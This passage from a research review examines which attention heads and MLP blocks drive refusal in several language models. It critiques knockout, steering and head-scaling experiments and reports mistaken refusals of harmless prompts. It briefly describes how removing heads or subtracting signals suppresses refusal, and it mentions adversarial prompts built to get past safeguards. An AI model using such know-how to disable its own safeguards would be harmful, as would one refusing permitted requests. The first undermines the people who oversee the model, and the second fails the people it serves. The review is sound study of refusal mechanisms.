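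Bosco and Srinivasan found that fresh directions from the output of the MLP block worked as well as those from attention. Plotting a layer profile along both a fresh and an accumulated direction would show how much the curve depends on which direction is used.

### Correlation with refusal across layers

Another kind of profile measures how well the signal at each layer predicts the answer. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, sampled five answers to each prompt from Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger reasoning model, and had a second model judge whether each was a refusal. Weighting the answers by their likelihood gave every prompt a refusal score $c(x)$ between −1 and 1. The researchers then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto each layer's refusal direction $v_\ell$ and computed the correlation

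$$\rho_\ell=\text{corr}\left(x_\ell\cdot v_\ell,\ c(x)\right)$$

It peaked at 0.835 in layer 42, deep in the network.

A correlation avoids the problem of stream length, because multiplying every projection at a layer by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot detect amplification, since a layer that doubled the refusal signal on every prompt would also leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation can even rise when a layer adds no refusal signal, if that layer removes unrelated variation.

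The mix of prompts may also have raised the correlation. The directions came from a set that combined politically sensitive questions with mathematics, programming and everyday conversation. If the test prompts were similarly varied, recognising a political question would predict refusal fairly well, since the unmodified model refused 92% of a separate set of sensitive questions. Computing the correlation within the sensitive questions alone would better separate recognising a political question from refusing it.

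García-Ferrero and colleagues also define "refusal" more broadly than Frank does with the logit lens, counting evasive and state-aligned answers as refusals. A signal in a deep layer could predict such answers well without raising the probability of "I'm sorry".

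## How the heads vary with prompts, model size and training

Most of the evidence on gates and amplifiers comes from three models and a few sets of prompts. If these roles are a general feature of refusal, similar heads should appear with other prompts and in models of different sizes or with different training.

### Different prompts

Frank ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B on three sets of political prompts, with 24, 32 and 120 pairs. L22.H7, L23.H2 and L22.H4 were the top three amplifiers on every set, but about half of the heads ranked 7 to 20 changed with the prompts. Because all three sets concern politics, it is unclear whether the same heads strengthen refusals of harmful requests.

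Version 1 also reported that the top ten heads in the interchange test were perfectly stable, with a Jaccard index of 1.0 when Frank resampled the pairs. This figure is uninformative because Frank had interchanged only ten heads, so every resample had to give the same top ten.

In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate gate changed from L13.H18 with 16 pairs to L27.H1 with 120. Frank took this as a reason to use at least 120 pairs for the main results. Sampling noise alone could cause such a change, since the standard error of an average is 2.7 times as large with 16 pairs as with 120.

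For example, suppose one head has a true necessity of 1%, ten others have none, and each head's result varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 16 pairs, the highest score among the ten averages about 1.5%, so it will often exceed the first head's score. With 120 pairs, it averages about 0.6%, and the first head usually scores higher.

### Correcting for the number of heads

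The same problem grows with the number of heads in a search. If each of $N$ independent heads has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^N$$

This is 40% for ten heads and practically 100% for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, about 58 of which would pass by luck.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they measured how well each attention head's output separates cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in ranks above a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance.

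The outcomes within each question were shuffled 200 times to estimate how high the best head could score by chance. After each shuffle, every head was rescored and only the highest score was kept. A head's score on the unshuffled outcomes had to exceed the 95th percentile of these 200 maxima.

The correction changes which results pass. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best of 336 heads scored 0.742 and failed because the threshold was also 0.742. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 1,024 heads scored 0.716 but passed because the threshold was 0.701. In seven of the eight models, the best head also scored higher than the best layer of the residual stream. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to choosing among hundreds of heads instead of about thirty layers, not to any special role of the heads.

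They had also planned to apply a second threshold, set two standard deviations above each head's average score on shuffled outcomes. It proved unreliable because the shuffled scores of many heads included extreme values, which inflated the standard deviation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head scored 0.840, which was above the corrected threshold of 0.821 but below the head's own threshold of 0.924. For scans of this size, they recommend using only the threshold based on the maxima.

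Frank's sign-flip test for L17.H17 follows the same principle but corrects for only the ten heads tested, not all 1,152. This correction is enough if the pairs used to choose the ten heads don't overlap with the pairs used to test them.

A corrected threshold protects against chance results but not against a systematic difference between the prompts. Aamir and Bin Adil found that 57.1% of heads in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their individual thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. Heads in the first layer have barely processed the text, so they were probably responding to differences in how the users' objections were worded. Heads could also exceed their thresholds on Frank's political pairs because the subject changes between the prompts.

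### Screens of nine more models

Beyond the three main models, Frank screened nine others with 120 pairs each. For each model, the screen named one candidate from the interchange test and the head with the largest effect in the directional test:

| Model | Interchange candidate | Necessity | Strongest head in directional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 3.0% | L23.H15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 2.4% | L18.H15 |
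| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 1.0% | L31.H25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 1.9% | L24.H7 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 4.7% | L19.H23 |
| Phi-4 | L38.H25 | 2.6% | L24.H15 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 3.2% | L56.H3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 2.0% | L23.H48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 1.3% | L77.H5 |

These candidates had to meet a looser standard than L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, because the screens add average necessity and average sufficiency instead of multiplying them. A head can therefore score well without having both. For example, a head with necessity of 3% and sufficiency of −0.5% scores 2.5 points and ranks above a head with 1.1% and 0.9%, which scores 2.0, although the first fits the amplifier pattern and the second fits the gate pattern. The sign-flip result for L17.H17 used the product, so it doesn't carry over to heads chosen by the sum.

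The screens also can't show that any head is an amplifier, because Frank did not knock out the candidates and measure what later heads write. This experiment would be impossible in three of the nine models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, because their candidates are in the last layer and no attention heads come after them. Swapping such a head's activation at the prompt positions can change at most the first token of the fixed answer, because the last layer's output at earlier positions does not affect predictions at later ones.

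Version 1 nevertheless stated that where the two columns of heads differ, the candidate is the gate and the head with the largest directional effect is the strongest amplifier. An amplifier has to come after its gate, but in none of the nine models is the head with the largest directional effect in a later layer than the candidate. Of the five models in version 1 where the two heads differ, only Qwen3-8B has them in the right order.

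The paper's claim narrowed across its versions. Version 1 described a recurring "gate-amplifier attention motif" in nine models, three of which had the full set of tests. A version between the first and the sixth extended the motif to twelve models. Version 6 keeps the twelve models but calls the nine additional results "operational screens" and the heads "candidates". It also states that the results don't imply that heads in different models correspond to one another.

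### Larger models

Four of the twelve models have a larger relative from the same generation. In each pair, the strongest single head in the directional test has a smaller effect in the larger model:

| Pair | Largest directional effect (nats per token) | Candidate's necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) to Phi-4 (14B) | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
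| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |

The largest effect of a single head in Gemma-2-9B is about an eighth of that in Gemma-2-2B, and the number of heads alone doesn't account for the drop. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and Gemma-2-9B has 672, so if the work were spread equally over all heads, each head's effect would fall only to about a third. Larger models may also compensate better when one head changes, or the chosen direction may fit their heads less well.

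The effect also depends on more than model size. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the largest effect is 0.906 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.137 in Qwen3-8B and 0.015 in Mistral-7B. This sixty-fold difference is slightly larger than the drop from Qwen2.5-7B to a model ten times its size. Necessity doesn't change consistently with size either, and nearly triples from the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger one.

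In all four pairs, the candidate is relatively deeper in the larger model. For example, it is halfway through Gemma-2-2B and 90% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. Version 1 suggested that larger models need more layers to detect sensitive content before routing can begin. Version 6 drops that explanation and notes that Frank did not test whether the pattern holds for other target answers.

Frank also compared generations of Qwen in an exploratory screen with 24 pairs. Refusal of the political prompts rose from 4% in Qwen2.5-7B to 33% in Qwen3-8B, then fell to 0% in both Qwen3.5 models. The direct score of the top head also peaked in Qwen3-8B. At most two of the top 20 heads had the same label in different generations. Head labels have no common meaning in separately trained models, so this small overlap doesn't establish version 1's conclusion that the circuit had moved. Renumbering the heads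 in a layer, together with their weights, would leave a model's output unchanged, so the same circuit could have different labels in the next generation.

### Three training methods on three base models

Finished chat models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of the base model from that of the training method by applying three training methods to each of three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

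Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

The training data was only partly fixed, although the researchers describe it as fixed. The SFT data combined 16,000 harmless prompts with 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO also needs rejected answers, so for that method they instead used 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. Differences between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come from the data.

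Gemma refused 36.0% of harmless test questions after SFT, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after Ra-SFT. The refusal directions also differed by training method. In all three base models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction.

The layer profiles show a similar split. Relative to the length of the stream, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in layers 22 to 27 in Llama after SFT and ORPO, much as it did in Qwen. After Ra-SFT it rose gradually in both models, without a sharp peak. Gemma was less regular. After ORPO the difference was highest in late layers, and after Ra-SFT it was high in layers 24 to 26 and again in layers 36 and 37. Whether the refusal signal builds up in the middle layers, where Frank places Qwen's amplifiers, therefore depends partly on how the model learned to refuse.

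To see which components mattered, the researchers took the five layers with the largest causal effects and swapped the outputs of their MLP blocks and leading attention heads between harmful and harmless prompts. If $L$ is the difference between the logits of the likeliest refusal and compliance tokens, the effect of component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c=\frac{L(\text{harmful},\ c\leftarrow\text{harmless})-L(\text{harmful})}{L(\text{harmless})-L(\text{harmful})}$$

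A value of 1 means swapping this one component makes the model respond as it would to a harmless prompt. A negative value means the swap strengthens refusal, so the component normally weakens refusal on harmful prompts.

The next table lists the component with the largest effect in each of the nine models. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation between the original ranking and rankings from resampled prompts, where 1 means the order never changed.

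| Base model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L30.H25 (0.75) | MLP, layer 31 (0.81) | MLP, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 (0.45) | MLP, layer 39 (0.93) | MLP, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 (0.79) | MLP, layer 31 (0.90) | MLP, layer 32 (0.87) |

An attention head ranks first only in Llama after SFT, and its effect is −0.33, so it behaves like a counter-refusal head. Its effect shrinks to −0.20 after Ra-SFT and −0.15 after ORPO, while MLP blocks become dominant. After Ra-SFT, the MLP block in layer 31 has an effect of +0.90. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a shift from attention heads to MLP blocks, but the head that lost influence had been opposing refusal, so this is not a shift away from amplifier heads.

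In Qwen, MLP blocks have the largest effects under all three methods. After ORPO, the strongest head has an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the strongest MLP block. After Ra-SFT, the strongest MLP block reduces refusal, with an effect of −0.36.

Gemma's results are harder to interpret. After SFT and ORPO, every component tested had an effect between +0.24 and +0.47. Their order changed with the prompts, which is unsurprising when the effects are so similar. Nguyen and colleagues call this encoding redundant, but the effects would fit better with components that depend on one another, such as heads in series. If the components could replace one another, swapping just one should have little effect. Ten components with effects of at least 0.24 also add up to 2.4 or more, well over the whole gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

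### What this means for a recurring head circuit

These results are evidence against the idea that refusal generally depends on a few attention heads that promote it. Training the same base model with a different method changed which components mattered most and sometimes whether they promoted or opposed refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng reported a weak link between detection heads and refusal heads in Llama 3, which also suggests that models differ in this respect.

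These results don't contradict Frank's knockout results for Qwen3-8B, though. The Qwen components that Nguyen and colleagues name are all in layers 31 and 32, so their search may not have included the gate in layer 17 or the amplifiers in layers 22 and 23. They also compared whole MLP blocks with single heads, and their Qwen models learned to refuse from different data than the released chat model did.

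Heads can be compared more closely across versions of Gemma-2-9B, because models trained from the same base weights should keep the same head numbering. Frank's screen identified L38.H14 and L24.H7. In Nguyen and colleagues' trained versions, the strongest heads were L40.H14 after SFT and L40.H12 after ORPO. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so the methods as well as the training could explain the mismatch.

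Nguyen and colleagues trained each combination of base model and method only once. Resampling the prompts can't show how much the results would vary between training seeds. Even rerunning the same ORPO-trained Gemma model switched the label between refusal and compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Training several copies per method and running Frank's knockout on each would show whether gates and amplifiers form reliably, only with some methods, or partly by chance.

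### Refusal heads in a reasoning model

Some models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, which changes the text that refusal heads can attend to. *When Thinking Backfires* studied Qwen3-4B, whose template inserts an empty reasoning span when the user turns reasoning off. The model's activations separated refusals from compliant answers more clearly at this empty span than within written reasoning, where the two overlapped.

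The researchers therefore looked for heads that attend strongly to the empty span just before the answer begins. L10.H16, for example, attends to this span when reasoning is off, but to the word "assistant" in the template when reasoning is on. The most "influential" of these heads were mostly in the lower layers. "Influential" seems to mean that the attention pattern appeared on many prompts, not that the head had a large effect.

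Removing these heads lowered an internal refusal score at the empty span more than removing random heads did, so they appear to contribute to the refusal signal there. Like Frank's amplifiers, they attend to formatting rather than the sensitive words. But a head in layer 10 comes before layer 17, where Frank found the gate in the larger Qwen3-8B. If the two models are organised alike, such a head could pass information to the gate but not amplify its output.

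Fine-tuning the model on reasoning tasks left the shift in attention intact but made refusals and compliant answers harder to tell apart at the empty span. So a head can keep attending to the same place while the refusal signal there weakens, which is another reason not to identify amplifiers by attention alone.

### Training that spreads safety over more heads

Training can also change how many heads refusal depends on. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* first ranked heads by the size of their writes along a refusal direction. This ranking ignores the sign of the write, so it can include counter-refusal heads. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a few heads, including L12.H0 and L16.H30, ranked near the top on all 50 harmful prompts tested. Most of the high-ranking heads were in the middle to upper layers, unlike those in Qwen3-4B.

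The researchers then trained models with attention head dropout, which switches off a random set of heads at each training step. If $p$ is the probability of switching off a head, its write $w_h$ becomes

$$w_h'=\frac{m_h}{1-p}\,w_h$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average write unchanged. A model trained this way can't rely on any one head being available, which should encourage it to learn safe behaviour in several heads at once.

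After this training, removing the highest-ranked heads led to less harmful answers than removing the same number had before. The researchers conclude that safety now depends on more heads. But dropout trains a model to work with heads missing, and the removal test measures that same ability. The model could still rely on a few heads in normal operation and have learned to use others only when those are missing. Comparing each head's output in the intact models before and after training would distinguish these explanations.

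Dropout might also discourage amplification by heads in series. With $p=0.1$, a chain of three heads is complete in 73% of training steps, whereas heads in parallel don't depend on one another. If models adapt to this, heads trained with dropout should depend less on a single gate. Frank's knockout test could measure that dependence.

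## What strengthening or removing the heads does to answers

The experiments so far measure logits, projections or the likelihood of a fixed answer, but a user sees only the text. Removing a head can clearly change these internal measurements without changing the text, because the remaining refusal signal may still be strong enough to make the model refuse.

Suppose the log-odds that a model refuses are 6, which means it refuses 99.8% of the time, and each of ten heads adds 1 to the log-odds. Removing one head lowers the log-odds to 5 and the refusal rate to 99.3%, a difference too small to notice in a few dozen answers. Removing all ten lowers the log-odds to −4 and the refusal rate to less than 2%.

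Other components may also compensate when heads are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this for whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. In reasoning models, the written reasoning can also compensate. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this reasoning and the residual stream carry refusal in parallel, so changing the activations has less effect if the reasoning stays the same.

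### Removing groups of heads

Frank tested the effect on real answers from Phi-4-mini. The model answered 120 prompts from the safety set under six conditions, giving 720 answers. Two human annotators who did not know the conditions labelled 198 of these, 33 per condition, as refusals or non-refusals. They agreed on 194, and a third annotator settled the other four. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.948.

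| Heads removed | Refusals | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | |
| Gate only | 32 of 33 | −3.0 (−15.3 to +7.7) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 | −75.8 (−87.2 to −56.0) |
| Older mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 | −57.6 (−72.8 to −37.8) |

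The conditions did not all cover the same prompts, so Frank also compared answers to identical prompts. Fifteen prompts had labels both at baseline and without the ten-head group. The answers to eleven of these changed from refusal to non-refusal, and none changed the other way.

Refusal in Phi therefore seems to depend on heads in several layers together. The model can refuse without the gate, and usually without either single-layer group, even though layer 13 contains the gate and layer 16 contains the top amplifier. But the intervals for the single-layer groups are wide enough to include a drop of more than 20 points.

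The comparison also doesn't show whether the spread across layers matters or only the number of heads, since the single-layer groups have five and seven heads and the cross-layer group has ten. General damage to the model could explain part of the drop, because none of the conditions removed ten random heads and an incoherent answer can be labeled a non-refusal. The 26-head group had a smaller effect than the ten-head group, which could be due to chance or to heads in the larger group that oppose refusal.

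A threshold and compensation would both explain why removing a few heads has little effect and removing more has a large one. One could tell them apart by removing the ten heads one after another and tracking the log-odds of refusing. The log-odds would fall steadily with a threshold, even while the answers stayed the same, but would hardly move with compensation until few substitutes were left.

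In Gemma-2-2B, Frank found that removing all the selected groups together lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count, even though knocking out Gemma's gate had weakened two of the three later heads tested. One non-refusal in 30 is compatible with a true non-refusal rate of up to about 17%, so the test could have missed a modest effect but not one as large as Phi's. Gemma may refuse these prompts by a wide margin, or its MLP blocks may carry enough of the signal without the heads.

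### Whether the internal score predicts refusal

Researchers could skip the human labels if a change in the internal refusal signal reliably predicted a change in the answer. Frank tested this in Phi on 96 answers given under intervention, all to prompts that also had a labelled baseline answer. For each answer, Frank measured how far the intervention moved the residual stream along a sensitive-minus-control direction from the middle layers, and compared this shift with whether the model refused.

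Across all conditions, the correlation was 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.61. After Frank removed the average differences between conditions, it was −0.09, with an interval of −0.38 to 0.22. The score helps distinguish interventions that prevent many refusals from those that prevent few, but there is no sign that it predicts which prompts' answers will change within an intervention.

Both figures can be right. For example, one intervention might lower the score by about 1 unit and leave every refusal in place, while another lowers it by about 5 units and stops most refusals. Pooling the two gives a clear correlation between the drop in score and the loss of refusals, even if answers whose score fell by 6 units under the second intervention are no more likely to change than those whose score fell by 4.

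The data only weakly constrain the correlation of −0.09, because a correlation needs variation in both quantities. In three of the five intervention conditions, the model refused 30 to 32 of 33 prompts, so refusals barely varied. The two large groups share 15 and 25 prompts with the baseline, so the adjusted figure depends mainly on about 40 answers. Frank concludes that the score cannot serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour on individual prompts.

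García-Ferrero and colleagues found a correlation of 0.835 across different prompts in an unmodified Qwen3-Next-80B. Frank asked whether a forced change in the signal predicts a change in one answer, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### A refusal signal in a model that seldom refuses

The results for Qwen3-8B have a more basic problem. The "refusal signal" was averaged over 120 political prompts, but by an automated count the model refused only nine of them. These were all eight prompts about Tiananmen Square and one about Falun Gong. The model answered all eight prompts about Hong Kong factually, and half of those about Tibet factually and half with a slant.

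The automated labels probably miss some refusals. In a separate run, an automated check found nine refusals, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. Both raters included all nine, but nobody resolved the disagreement between them. Evasive answers are hard to classify, but even by the higher count, the model answered most of the prompts.

The gate must affect L22.H7 even on prompts that the automated labels count as answered, because refused prompts alone can't explain the knockout results. With the gate off, the average change in L22.H7 was −0.0280, with a 95% interval about 0.017 wide. If the change came only from nine refused prompts, it would have to average −0.37 on those nine. Resampling would then give an interval at least 0.035 wide, twice the actual width, because the number of refused prompts would vary between samples.

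The same calculation with 22 refusals gives an interval at least 0.021 wide, which is still too wide. With 44 refusals, the width is about 0.013, which would fit. So the knockout effect could be limited to refusals only if the more generous rater's count is closer to the truth and also holds for the run that Frank measured.

Otherwise, the heads in Qwen mostly raise the logits of refusal words by too little to change the answer. This would still be a refusal signal if the signal is defined as a projection onto refusal tokens. But evidence that L22.H7 strengthens such a signal does not show that the head helps the model refuse. The human-scored test in Phi avoids this problem because the model refused every baseline prompt that the annotators labelled.

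### Increasing the detection signal

If many prompts fall short of a threshold, a stronger signal should push some of them over it. Frank tested this in Qwen on the harmless control prompts, grouped by their matched sensitive topic. The test added a multiple of the average sensitive-minus-control difference to the residual stream at the detection layer, before the gate.

The effect varied by topic. At the highest strength, the model refused six of the eight controls matched to internal Communist Party politics, six of the eight matched to Xinjiang and four of the eight matched to the Great Firewall. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers instead. Subtracting the signal from the Tiananmen prompts lowered refusals from eight to none.

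With eight prompts per topic, a count of six refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate from 35% to 97%, so the difference between six and four is weak evidence of a real change. The difference between six and none is stronger evidence, although the labels were automated and Frank did not check them at each strength. The detection signal clearly influences refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that its effect passes through the gate or the amplifiers. Adding the signal with the gate knocked out would test that.

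Joad and colleagues found that a stronger push soon has little left to change on harmful prompts but goes on affecting harmless ones. They steered Gemma-2-9B with a safety-refusal direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model had responded wrongly to half of each:

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
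| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

As the strength increases from 10 to 60, refusals of harmful prompts rise by only 5 points, while refusals of harmless ones nearly quadruple. Testing only harmful prompts would make the extra signal appear to do almost nothing.

The strengths are hard to compare between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* added refusal directions to harmless control prompts and found a large rise in refusals in its tuned Llama model, a moderate one in Qwen and a small one in Gemma. This may partly reflect how large the added direction was relative to the residual stream, since Joad and colleagues chose a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B but 2.5 for Llama-3-8B.

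### Scaling up the refusal heads

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng strengthened the components directly. They multiplied the output weights of a head $h$ by a constant:

$$W_{O,h}\leftarrow\alpha\,W_{O,h}$$

This makes the head's output $\alpha$ times as long. It doesn't change the output's direction or the head's attention pattern, at least until changes in earlier layers reach the head. They doubled the outputs of the top 3% of detection heads, the top 3% of refusal heads, or both. In some runs they also multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then gave the models adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests altered to get past refusal, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge whether each answer was safe.

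The safety columns below come from that test. The last two columns show how often the original and permanently edited models refused 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each permanent edit used the combination that had worked best in that model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe, original | Safe, refusal heads doubled | Safe, all three types scaled | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, edited |
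|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 92 | 97 | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 | 75 | 95 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 65 | 87 | 31.6 | 48.3 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 | 18 | 45 | 19.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 46 | 89 | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 88 | 100 | 26.1 | 35.9 |
| Average | 42.2 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 34.1 | 41.3 |

Doubling the refusal heads alone raised average safety by about 22 points, and scaling both kinds of heads and the neurons raised it by about 43. The study's headline result, a rise from 43.2% to 69.7%, comes from a harder test in which the researchers rebuilt the adversarial prompts against each permanently edited model. These edits scale both kinds of heads in every model, but the neurons only in some. The harder test has no result for refusal heads alone, so the 69.7% is not comparable with the 64.0% in the table.

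The gains came with lower accuracy and more mistaken refusals. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7 points according to the abstract, but the detailed results average to a drop of 2.0. Some drops were larger, such as Qwen2.5's loss of 7.7 points on a test of physical common sense. Chu, Sun and Weng describe the rise in mistaken refusals as modest, but the share of harmless prompts that Mistral refused rose by about half, from 31.6% to 48.3%. Only Llama 2, which had refused the most to begin with, refused fewer harmless prompts than before.

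A safe answer is not always a refusal, since off-topic or incoherent text can also pass as safe. The researchers also searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. With the refusal heads doubled, the average share of answers with such a phrase rose from 42.3% to 54.8%, a smaller increase than in the safety rate. In Qwen2.5, the share fell from 28% to 22% while the safety rate rose from 27% to 46%. The list of phrases is crude and includes words such as "However". Still, at least in Qwen2.5, doubling the "refusal heads" seems to have made answers safer mostly without producing more ordinary refusals.

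Scaling the refusal heads too far reduced safety. With the detection heads doubled and the neurons unchanged, raising the refusal heads' factor from 2 to 4 lowered safety from 99% to 49% in Llama 3 and from 85% to 5% in Llama 2, leaving both models less safe than their unmodified versions. The oversized head outputs probably disturbed the rest of the computation, partly because normalisation shrinks every other signal when a few heads greatly increase the norm of the residual stream.

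### Lever or amplifier

These results show that making the heads' writes larger changes what the model does, but not that the heads amplify anything in the unmodified model. A head that always adds 1 unit toward refusal will add 2 after its weights double, whether or not it reads a signal from an earlier head, because the gain comes from the researcher's scaling.

The joint results give a rough test of whether detection heads and refusal heads work in series. If the refusal heads write in proportion to what the detection heads send them, doubling either group turns 1 unit of signal into 2, and doubling both turns it into 4. The joint gain is then 3 units, while the separate gains add up to only 2. If the groups contributed independently, the joint gain would equal the sum of the separate gains.

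Log-odds are a better scale for this comparison than percentages, which cannot rise above 100. In Mistral, doubling the detection heads raised the log-odds of a safe answer by 1.73, and doubling the refusal heads raised them by 1.02. Doubling both raised them by 2.22, less than the separate gains combined (2.75). The joint gain was also smaller than the sum in Llama 3 and both Qwen models, and larger only in Llama 2 and Guanaco.

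The scaling results therefore give little evidence that the two groups multiply each other's effects. They don't rule it out, because the multiplication wouldn't show if the refusal heads were already close to their maximum output. The rates also come from single runs, and repeating the tests with different random seeds changed some of them by several points. Chu, Sun and Weng's experiment swapping the detection heads' outputs is better evidence that refusal heads depend on detection heads, because it didn't change the weights.

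Other work has changed model behaviour by scaling attention heads, without assuming a chain from gate to amplifier. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) scaled down heads that react too strongly to sensitive words, which reduced mistaken refusals while largely preserving safety. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) used 30 to 120 example prompts to learn which heads to scale and by how much. Its defence against adversarial prompts worked best when it scaled about 20 to 30% of all heads, and was much weaker and less consistent when it scaled 1%.

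*AttentionSwitch* also compared one scaling factor per head with a separate factor for each dimension of the head's activation, which can change the activation's direction. On average over five models, the single factor led to fewer mistaken refusals (10.1% compared with 12.7%) and about as many rejected attacks. Scaling the heads' existing output was therefore enough, without changing its direction, but the best results involved far more heads than the few that Frank identifies as gates and amplifiers.
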